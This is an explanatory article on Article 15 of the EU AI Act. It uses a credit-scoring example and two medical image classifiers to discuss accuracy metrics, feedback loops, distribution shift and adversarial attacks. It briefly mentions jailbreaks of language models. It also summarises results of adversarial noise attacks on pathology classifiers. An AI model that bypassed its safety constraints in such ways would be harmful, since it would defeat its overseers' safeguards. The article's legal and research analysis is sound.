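# Article 15 of the EU AI Act: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems

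## What Article 15 requires, of whom and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI systems with light duties or none. Its heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk ones. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates loan applicants, or assists in robotic surgery.

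Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk AI systems, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must do its task well, keep doing it when something breaks or its surroundings change, and withstand people who try to subvert it. The article sets no thresholds, test methods or approved metrics for how well a system must do these things, and most disputes about the article arise from that omission.

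### The five paragraphs

The full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page has five paragraphs. Paragraph 2 applies only to the Commission. The other four bind the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name.

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, providers must design the system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a clause-by-clause legal analysis, note that other provisions use "lifetime", which may mean the same as "lifecycle" or cover only the system's working life. For consistency, they draw on a measure from machine learning,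 the variance of a metric over time. For example, one could record a system's accuracy each month and calculate how far the figures scatter around their mean. Some scatter is unavoidable because training starts from random values and data samples differ, so someone must still decide how much is acceptable. A slow decline, which should worry a regulator, can also produce the same variance as harmless month-to-month noise.

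Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology institutes to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It sets no deadline and no duty to produce a result. It covers accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. This is the only duty in the article that an outsider can confirm has been met by reading a document, although the provider chooses the metric.

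Paragraph 4 covers robustness and requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside the system or in its environment. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. These may include backup and fail-safe plans, but the paragraph does not require them. For systems that keep learning after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data that the system later receives.

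Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires the system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The defences must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or feeding the model inputs designed to mislead it.

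These requirements apply to AI systems, whereas most of the relevant research tests models. A system also includes sensors, databases, a user interface and any filters before and after the model. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, followed by an overall judgement of the system. This reading seems right, though nobody has yet laid down how to combine the assessments. A fallback that hands doubtful cases to a person can make a system robust even when its model is brittle, but a sound model does not protect a system whose database can be tampered with.

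### Which systems, which firms, and how they show compliance

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. This covers many medical devices. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit scoring, unless it poses no significant risk of harm.

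Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirements. A deployer, such as a bank that buys a scoring system and uses it, is not responsible for Article 15 compliance unless it becomes the provider, for instance by selling the system under its own name or substantially modifying it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, specifies what the original provider must then give the new one: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use does not have to provide any of this.

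A provider that breaches Article 16 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99(4). For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 regulation extended that rule to small mid-caps, the next size up.

The Act relies on technical standards to spell out what "appropriately" robust means in practice, as EU product law has long done. The legislator states the requirements in general terms, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn them into procedures and tests. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but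 a provider that doesn't follow them has to argue from the wording of Article 15 alone, which is difficult because "appropriate" is vague.

Every provider is in that position for now. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable that its research service updated in October 2026, counts only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, and that standard covers quality management.

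Standards also affect who checks that a system complies. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside assessor, so the provider of a credit-scoring system, for example, assesses its own system before release. For products, the law for that sector determines who does the assessment. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of an AI product may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, for all the requirements on high-risk systems. If these left a gap in covering Article 15, the manufacturer could not skip the outside assessor.

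General-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable large models, come under Article 55 instead, where the duty attaches to the model, whatever system it is used in. Their providers must evaluate the models, test them adversarially, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft and misuse, but need not meet a set level of accuracy or robustness (Chee, 2025, *AI Models With Systemic Risks Given Pointers on Complying With EU Rules*).

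### Accidents and attacks

Paragraphs 4 and 5 both address systems that stop performing as they should, but they cover different causes. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and a classifier begins to err because the new images look slightly different, that is a robustness problem under paragraph 4. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, which includes someone altering the images on purpose to make the classifier err, even if the wrong outputs are identical.

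Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" more broadly than Article 15 does, and divide it into non-adversarial and adversarial robustness. Nolte and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that the first falls under paragraph 4 and the second under paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. Under this rule, an engineer who reports good adversarial robustness is supplying evidence for paragraph 5 but not paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues would also place jailbreaks, in which users trick a language model into bypassing its safety constraints, under cybersecurity.

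The Commission first separated accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal for the Act, which placed attacks under cybersecurity. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission had published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, the conceptual basis of the Act. Their principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resilience to attack and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper still listed attacks under "robustness and accuracy". Recital 27 of the final Act keeps the older usage, in which technical robustness includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use. Recitals are not binding, but the EU's Court of Justice relies on them heavily, so a litigant could base an argument on this wording.

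A bigger difficulty is that the AI Act uses "cybersecurity" more narrowly than the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 does. The 2019 Act defines it as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other people from cyber threats. A cyber threat is any potential circumstance, event or action that could do harm, which includes accidents. The AI Act splits this concept in two and uses the term "cybersecurity" for only one part.

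The meaning of "cybersecurity" matters because, under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. On the narrow meaning, the certificate helps only with paragraph 5, but on the broad one, a provider could argue that it also covers accidental faults, and so part of paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues see a risk of regulatory ambiguity. The narrow reading looks safer, since Article 15 itself treats robustness and cybersecurity as separate. Specifying precisely what each certificate covers would remove most of the problem.

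The 2026 amendment added a similar rule in Article 42(3), repeating one from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. There is no equivalent rule for accuracy and robustness.

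### How strict the duty is

The wording of the standard varies between paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires only that they be "resilient". Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" has no upper limit, because a provider can nearly always add another backup or another round of testing.

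Nolte and colleagues reconcile "appropriate" in paragraph 1 with "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 by treating the first as the principle and the second as its application to robustness. Articles 8 and 9 limit what this requires. Article 8(1) ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a provider need not invent new defences. Article 9, on risk management, calls for an appropriate balance between measures and allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. The balance matters because hardening a model may reduce its accuracy. Researchers disagree on whether that trade-off is real or avoidable, but where it occurs, Article 9 does not require the provider to maximise resilience whatever the loss of accuracy. Because risk management must continue throughout the system's life, the required level of resilience can rise. A defence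 that is experimental today may be ordinary practice in a few years, and a provider that lacks it will then need to explain why.

They find the cybersecurity duty slightly weaker, because no provider can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. Accidental faults lie mostly within the provider's control, which in their view justifies the higher duty of care.

That last step is open to doubt. A provider controls neither a hospital's choice of scanner nor a hacker's choice of target. The wording can also support the reverse ranking, because "as possible" often softens a duty in legal drafting, while "shall be resilient" is qualified only by the next sentence, on solutions appropriate to the risks. No court has had to choose between the two rankings. The choice may matter less than it seems, because Articles 8 and 9 limit both duties in the same way. Under either ranking, a provider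 would have to show what comparable systems achieve and why the remaining risk is acceptable, and both are hard to show without agreed measurements.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and a year later to Annex I products. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its recitals cite late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

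The regulation changed which products Article 15 covers but left the article's wording as it was. Annex I has two sections, and the requirements for high-risk systems apply directly only to products in Section A. Medical devices stay in Section A, but machinery moves to Section B, so Article 15 will no longer apply directly to machines that are high-risk only as products. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

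The requirements for medical devices could still change. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 for Section A products where the sector's own law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, and until it does, device makers cannot be sure how much of Article 15 will apply to them.

A provider that has lawfully placed even one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting Article 15, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives firms a reason to release before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged, even though the law is meant to keep systems up to the state of the art.

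The Commission also has a standing duty under Article 96 to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. It appears to have issued none on Article 15 by late November 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, deal only with whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The amended Act sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on applying its requirements alongside product law, but no deadline for guidance on what "appropriate" means.

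## A credit-scoring system that keeps learning: declared accuracy and feedback loops

Annex III of the AI Act lists AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. A typical system uses data such as income, debts and past repayments to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. The lender then refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above a cut-off.

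Accuracy should be easier to measure in credit scoring than in many other high-risk uses, because a borrower either repays or doesn't. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a report by the think tank CERRE, contrasts medicine, where the facts can often confirm or refute an output, with hiring, where it is unclear what would make a choice of candidate accurate. Credit scoring falls between the two, because the lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them.

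### What the provider must declare

The European Commission's *Article 13* page describes the accuracy declaration that Article 15(3) requires in the instructions for use. The provider must give the accuracy level that it tested and that the deployer can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that might change it. For a credit model, these would surely include a recession. The instructions must also cover any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance and, only "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups of people.

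The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists more detailed contents for the technical documentation, a file that the provider prepares for the authorities. These include accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system. Article 13 does not require the provider to give that explanation to a bank that buys the system, even though the bank relies on the accuracy figure.

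Nolte and colleagues interpret accuracy in the Act as an objective that various metrics can measure. They say the provider should choose metrics based on the system's purpose, the type of model and the data. They mention that imbalanced data, in which one outcome is much rarer than the other, calls for care. Loan default data is a standard example.

A provider can meet Article 15(3) by declaring a poor accuracy figure, provided the figure is true. This duty is one of many in the Act that concern paperwork. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and finds that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI, while most demand a process or a document.

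### How the choice of metric changes the figure

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and 500 of them would default. A lender that approves everyone is right about the 9,500 who repay, so its plain accuracy, the share of correct outputs, is 95%. Now suppose the lender instead uses a model that refuses 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom would have defaulted.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
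| Refused | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 300 + 8,800 = 9,100 people correctly, so its plain accuracy is 91%, lower than the 95% from approving everyone. But its recall, the share of defaulters it identifies, is 300 out of 500, or 60%, compared with zero for approving everyone. Its precision, the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The other 700 would have repaid.

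The better policy for the lender depends on what mistakes cost. If one default loses as much as ten good loans earn, approving everyone earns as much as 4,500 good loans (9,500 − 5,000), while using the model earns as much as 6,800 (8,800 − 2,000). The model is more profitable than approving everyone whenever a default loses more than about 2.3 good loans earn. An applicant will care more about the 700 wrongful refusals. A provider could truthfully declare 91%, 60% or 30%, and a bank that saw only one of these figures would know little about the system.

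The figures also depend on the cut-off. If the bank refused only the riskiest 500 applicants, and 200 of them would have defaulted, plain accuracy would rise to 94% and precision to 40%, while recall would fall to 40%. If the bank sets its own cut-off, the declared figures may describe one it never uses. Providers can avoid this by declaring the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. This measure doesn't depend on the cut-off, but it doesn't show how many good customers the bank will turn away. Precision and recall at several cut-offs, plus the default rate in the test data, would be far more useful.

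Declaring accuracy by group does not remove the problem. Say 2,000 of the applicants belong to a minority, and 5% of each group would default. The model refuses 400 minority applicants, of whom 60 would default, and 600 majority applicants, of whom 240 would default. Recall is 60% in both groups, so a provider that declares recall by group will report no difference. Yet the model refuses 340 of the 1,900 creditworthy minority applicants (18%), compared with 360 of the 7,600 creditworthy majority applicants (5%).

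CERRE recommends that guidelines or standards set consistent metrics for each high-risk domain, but concedes that this adds complexity and risks fragmenting the rules. For credit scoring, consistent metrics seem worth these drawbacks because lenders everywhere face the same two kinds of error. A European accuracy standard is still in draft, so for now providers choose their own metrics. Their choice also affects robustness, which engineers often measure as a loss of accuracy.

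### Outcomes the lender never sees

Once the system is in use, the lender has repayment records for the 9,000 people it approved, of whom 200 (2.2%) default. The default rate is 5% among all applicants and 30% among those refused, but the lender observes neither. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The declared accuracy therefore becomes hard to check. Calculating either precision or recall requires knowing how many refused applicants would have defaulted, which the bank doesn't know. It can calculate that 97.8% of approved applicants repaid, which looks better than the declared 91% but measures something different.

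Retraining on these records creates a feedback loop. When the model approves someone who then defaults, the default enters the data and the next version can learn from it, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, the data contain no sign of the mistake. Suppose the 1,000 refused applicants include 200 recent immigrants with no local credit history, whose true default rate is only 4%. Without loans they can't build a repayment record, so the next version has no evidence against the old estimate.

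How much damage this does depends on how the lender made its decisions. If it refused people only on the basis of data that the model also uses, a retrained model can still be accurate for the kinds of applicant who continue to get loans, but it has to extrapolate for the rest. If loan officers also relied on personal impressions, the records can be misleading even for the kinds of applicant who get loans, because those with weak finances who were accepted were the ones who made a good impression in person.

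*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model with one adjustable number accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone it accepts has the same outcome. A larger number always fits these observed cases better, so retraining raises it to the maximum allowed. The example proves that retraining can go badly wrong, though real loan books contain enough defaults to make a failure this extreme unlikely.

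The amount of missing data can still be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records of 390,644 applications to LendingClub, a US online lender. Of these, 53,367 led to loans and 337,277 to rejections. Among the loans, 8,644 (16%) ended in default. No outcome exists for the 86% of applicants whom LendingClub rejected. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all applicants could be anything from 2%, if every rejected person would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have. The credit department may also have reduced the loan amount recorded for an approved borrower, while a rejected application shows the full amount requested, so the amounts for the two groups are not directly comparable.

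Scoring rejected applicants with the existing model does not supply the missing repayment data. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a scorecard built on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones and took the results as evidence that the rejections were "data-driven rather than arbitrary". This test can show whether the scorecard agrees with the earlier decisions, but both could be wrong about the same people, and only repayment records would show that.

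### Approving some refusals at random

A lender can get the missing records by approving a random 10% of the people it would otherwise refuse. In the example, that means 100 extra loans, about 30 of which default. Each loan represents ten such applicants, so the lender counts it ten times. The 30 defaults therefore count as 300, and adding the 200 defaults among ordinary approvals gives 500 in 10,000, the true 5%. In general, the lender gives an approved applicant a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* was that applicant's probability of approval.

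The method is right on average, but any single sample will be a little off. With 100 extra loans, the estimated default rate is typically off by about 0.4 percentage points. Approving only 1% of refusals would cut the extra loans to ten and raise the typical error to 1.4 points. The same sample gives estimates of precision and recall, which makes it the most direct way to test the provider's declared accuracy in use.

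On the earlier assumption that a default costs as much as ten good loans earn, the 30 defaults and 70 repaid loans together cost the lender the earnings of 230 good loans, about 3% of its total. The loans also harm the 30 borrowers who take on debts they can't repay. The lender can limit the harm by keeping these loans small and by giving applicants near the cut-off a higher chance of approval than the worst risks. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive may require the second measure, because it allows a loan only where the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. Applicants with no chance of approval will be missing from the data, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

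*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), an early study of this problem, found in experiments on synthetic and real data that optimising decisions directly ("learning to decide") works better than improving a predictor ("learning to predict"). The experiments also showed that good decision rules often need a random element so that the lender keeps exploring.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates the effects of such decisions over time. Each simulated applicant has a credit score from 1 to 10, and a higher score means a better chance of repaying. A refusal leaves the score unchanged, while a loan can raise it. The simulation sets the cost of each approval at 0.8 to reflect how expensive defaults are, and measures unfairness as the gap between groups in approval rates among people who would repay. A new method, SELLF, designed for lenders that see outcomes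 only for approved applicants, reduced the gap to five percentage points. An "oracle" comparison with access to the missing outcomes got the same result.

This result suggests that missing outcomes need not make a lender less fair. But it depended on tuning a penalty term, and the researchers could check the true gap because they had programmed who would repay. A bank that tuned the same method on its own records would need something like the random sample to know whether it had worked.

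Random approvals also leave some feedback loops in place. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an "outcome feedback loop", in which a lender charges a higher interest rate to someone with a high predicted risk. The higher rate makes repayment harder. If the borrower defaults, the default seems to confirm the prediction and is included in the next round of training.

Article 15(4) requires the provider to reduce feedback loops "as far as possible", but a bank that buys the system decides who gets a loan. The provider can build in a random-approval function and explain it in the instructions for use, but it can't make the bank switch it on.

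### Loops around a fixed model

A feedback loop can form even if nobody retrains the model. A borrower's credit score usually rises after repayment and falls after default, and the new score feeds into the next decision. *FairSense* (2025) gives the example of two groups, one of which starts with lower average scores that the loop pushes down further over time. The strength of the effect depends on factors such as the approval threshold and how far a default lowers the score, and designers may struggle to predict their combined effect.

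The sentence on feedback loops in Article 15(4) applies only to systems that "continue to learn". Nolte and colleagues argue that fixed models are not exempt, because a loop can shift the data and reduce accuracy, so that the system breaches paragraph 1. They are right, but their argument does not cover loops that make predictions come true. If refusals and expensive loans leave a group poorer and therefore more likely to default, a model that rates its members as high risk can remain accurate. Paragraph 1 does little to prevent this, and discrimination law and the Act's rules on risk management are probably better legal tools.

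### When retraining calls for a new assessment

Many lenders retrain a model once or twice a year, test the new version and then release it. It is unclear whether such a system "continues to learn". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a model that updates itself after every repayment but not one that an analyst rebuilds each year. A scheduled process that retrains and releases a model with no human decision might or might not count. Excluding the yearly rebuild would be odd, because it uses the same 9,000 one-sided records and produces the same feedback loop. Providers would be wise to treat the feedback duty as covering both kinds of model.

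Retraining may also trigger a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires one after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 sets a lower bar by including changes that "may affect" compliance.

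The European Commission's *Article 43* page includes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider that relies on this exception can hardly deny that the feedback duty applies to its system. It might not need the exception, though, because the general definition already excludes planned changes for every kind of system.

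*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a CERRE paper that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, treats routine retraining as one of the unclear cases. Its example is a hiring system that a company retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between groups. Changing a cut-off through the vendor's own settings is another unclear case. The paper proposes that the Commission publish criteria, lists of changes that do and do not count, and numerical thresholds where feasible. A threshold would help a lender a good deal. If retraining lowers recall from 60% to 55%, nobody can now say whether compliance "is affected", because the Act does not specify what recall is appropriate.

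Schnurr also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and so how many later changes it covers. In credit scoring the provider carries out that assessment itself, so it both sets the scope and decides whether a later change falls outside it. Annex IV offers some protection by requiring a detailed description of the planned changes and of how the system will stay compliant. A plan to retrain every quarter on the same kinds of data, and to release the new version only if recall on a random sample stays above 55%, should meet this requirement, but a plan to "retrain as needed" should not.

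Schnurr notes that the Commission's general guide to EU product rules lets a manufacturer carry out a new assessment without repeating tests on anything the modification did not affect. For the AI Act, Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation when he wrote in June 2026.

### What consistent performance could mean

Nolte and colleagues' interpretation of "consistent" as low variance, which they draw from machine learning, fits a credit model badly. A model whose recall alternates each month between 58% and 62% has a standard deviation of two percentage points, and so does one whose recall falls steadily from 63.2% in January to 56.8% in December. A model whose recall stays at 20% has no variance. A model that improves through learning has more variance than one that doesn't, so a strict variance limit would count against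 the improvement that continued learning is supposed to bring.

It makes more sense to compare each period with the accuracy declared in the instructions for use, and to watch the trend. Only a fall below that level would need an explanation. Even then, whether performance has fallen depends on the metric. Suppose a recession raises the number of defaulters from 500 to 800 in 10,000 applicants, while the model still catches 60% of them and refuses the same share of good applicants. Recall stays at 60%, plain accuracy falls from 91% to 90%, and precision rises from 30% to 41%, but the number of defaulters who receive loans rises from 200 to 320.

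Loans also take months or years to go bad, so this month's default figures describe decisions made long ago. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists checks that an assessor could use for Article 15, including drift detection, which looks for changes in the incoming data. Drift detection can give an early warning when applicants start to differ from those in the training data, but it doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. The paper's check for accuracy is calibration, which compares the model's predicted risks with actual results. Among applicants with a predicted risk of 5%, for example, about 5% should default. A lender can test this only on people who received loans, so a model can pass even if its predictions are badly wrong for everyone who was refused.

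The July 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before Article 15 begins to apply to credit scoring. If the template requires only regular accuracy figures, lenders will be able to complete it using data on approved applicants alone. It should also require providers to explain how they estimate outcomes for rejected applicants.

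## Two medical image classifiers: resilience to changed conditions and to attack

Developers of medical image classifiers can test their systems more easily than lenders, who rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The developers can use archived images that doctors have already diagnosed, including images of healthy people. Choosing the test conditions is harder, because a classifier may encounter a new scanner, a different population or an image that someone has altered on purpose, and Article 15 does not specify how much of this it must withstand.

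*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that before a provider can test anything, it must decide which aspect of performance has to stay stable and within what limits ("robustness of what"), and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model. To show how much they can differ, the paper compares a 2018 test of a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from another country with a 2022 test of a kidney-cancer classifier under attack. Both classifiers were research models, but either would almost certainly be a high-risk medical device if a company sold it for diagnosis in the EU.

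### Choosing what has to stay stable

Suppose a classifier classifies 1,000 scans, 50 of which show disease. The hospital then replaces its scanner, and the classifier processes another 1,000 scans, 50 of which also show disease.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans found, of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Diseased scans missed | 5 | 20 |
| Healthy scans cleared, of 950 | 855 | 874 |
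| Healthy scans wrongly flagged | 95 | 76 |
| Plain accuracy | 90.0% | 90.4% |

Plain accuracy rises slightly, because 19 fewer false alarms outweigh 15 more missed patients. Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, falls from 90% to 60%. A provider that promised to keep plain accuracy within two points of its starting level would pass its own robustness test even though its classifier missed four times as many patients as before.

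Tamponi and colleagues say the provider should choose the metric based on which error does more harm. In tuberculosis screening, a false alarm usually means another test, while a missed patient goes untreated and may infect others, so sensitivity should come first. They also want tighter limits where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions, but give no figures.

Both medical studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of diseased images that the model flags against the share of healthy images that it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. Credit scoring uses the same measure, with defaulters and repayers in place of diseased and healthy images. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

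The AUROC would reveal many failures that plain accuracy hides, but it can miss others. If a new scanner lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking of the images and the AUROC would not change, but more diseased scans would fall below the hospital's fixed cut-off. A provider should therefore also report sensitivity at the cut-off that hospitals will use.

### Chinese X-rays and American X-rays

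The tuberculosis study concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use. Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018), in *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, used 662 X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, of which 326 showed signs of tuberculosis. They trained a convolutional neural network, the standard type of image model at the time, on 75% of these, used 15% for validation and kept 10% for testing. They then ran the model on 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland.

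The AUROC was 0.985 on the training images, 0.850 on the Shenzhen test images and 0.705 on the American ones. The first drop reflects overfitting, meaning that the model had learned peculiarities of its training images that did not carry over to new ones, even from the same hospital. Only the fall from 0.850 to 0.705 could come from the move to America. The size of that fall is uncertain because the Shenzhen figure is based on about 66 test images and could lie anywhere between roughly 0.76 and 0.94.

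The labels are a more serious problem, because the American dataset did not record tuberculosis. Its labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, covered 14 abnormalities, including hernias and collapsed lungs. A model that correctly found no tuberculosis in a patient with a hernia would count as having missed an abnormality. The researchers had changed the hospital, the population and the definition of a positive case at the same time, so the 0.145 drop can't be attributed to distribution shift alone. At a cut-off that gave 72% sensitivity in Shenzhen, the model classified 36.5% of the abnormal American X-rays as tuberculosis, which Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul saw as possible overdiagnosis.

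A better test for Article 15(4) would keep the definition of disease fixed and change the hospital or the scanner. *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021) comes closer. Its developers trained a system on X-rays from nine countries, fixed the cut-off in advance and tested it on X-rays from China, India, the US and Zambia. The Indian test set was independent of the training data. Across the four countries combined, the system found 88% of tuberculosis cases and correctly cleared 79% of people without the disease. Radiologists based in India averaged 75% and 84%. Varied training data probably helped, though the developers also used several other techniques to make the system generalise.

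The Act gives providers some reason to match their data to the place of use. Under Article 42(1), as amended in 2026 and reproduced on Holistic AI's *Article 42* page, a system trained and tested on data reflecting its intended geographical and functional setting is presumed to meet the data rule in Article 10(4). The presumption does not cover robustness, so a provider would still need to test how the system performs when the setting changes.

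### Kidney-cancer slides under attack

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, studied deliberate interference. Their model sorted kidney tumours into three subtypes, although Tamponi and colleagues describe the task as detecting kidney cancer. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained it on tissue slides from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and tested it on slides from 249 patients in Aachen, Germany. It reached an AUROC of 0.960 in that test, so it performed well after at least one change of hospital.

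The researchers then added faint noise to the test images to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. They attacked a convolutional network called ResNet and a vision transformer, a newer type of model that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They also hardened versions of both by including attacked images in the training data. The table gives the AUROC under their main attack at three strengths.

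| Model | No attack | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, hardened | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer, hardened | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Under the strongest of these attacks, the ordinary ResNet did worse than guessing. A pathologist would have been unlikely to notice the attack, since observers in a blinded trial began to see the noise only when it was more than a hundred times stronger. On a second task, classifying stomach cancers, ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.000, meaning it ranked essentially every case the wrong way round.

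The researchers compared six kinds of attack using another measure, the share of 450 image tiles on which each attack succeeded. At the highest of the three main strengths, success rates against the ordinary ResNet ranged from 24% to 56%. All six attacks succeeded less often against the vision transformer.

Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the risks in each setting: manipulation is plausible in digital pathology, and a chest X-ray model is likely to be used on new populations. A provider could not choose between the tests this way, though it may be a sensible way to set research priorities. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 apply to every high-risk system, so the tuberculosis classifier would also need evidence on attacks, and the kidney classifier would need testing at more than one new hospital.

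### Statistical, formal and empirical tests

Tamponi and colleagues explain that an international technical report adopted by the European standards bodies divides robustness tests into statistical, formal and empirical methods. A statistical test compares performance on altered data with performance on an unaltered reference set and allows a limited drop. Both AUROC comparisons above are statistical tests, although neither study set a limit on the drop in advance.

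Testing a classifier's sensitivity requires enough diseased cases. With 50 diseased scans, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish 90% from 85%. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,000 diseased scans. For a rare disease, a provider may struggle to find that many from a single new scanner.

Formal methods prove that a defined change cannot alter the result. Suppose a classifier flags any scan that scores above 0.5, and one scan scores 0.7. If a proof shows that changing every pixel by up to 1% can lower the score by at most 0.15, then no change within that limit, including one nobody has thought of, can make the classifier clear that scan. But the guarantee holds only for that scan and that kind of change, and a new scanner may alter contrast, sharpness and framing in ways that no simple limit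 describes.

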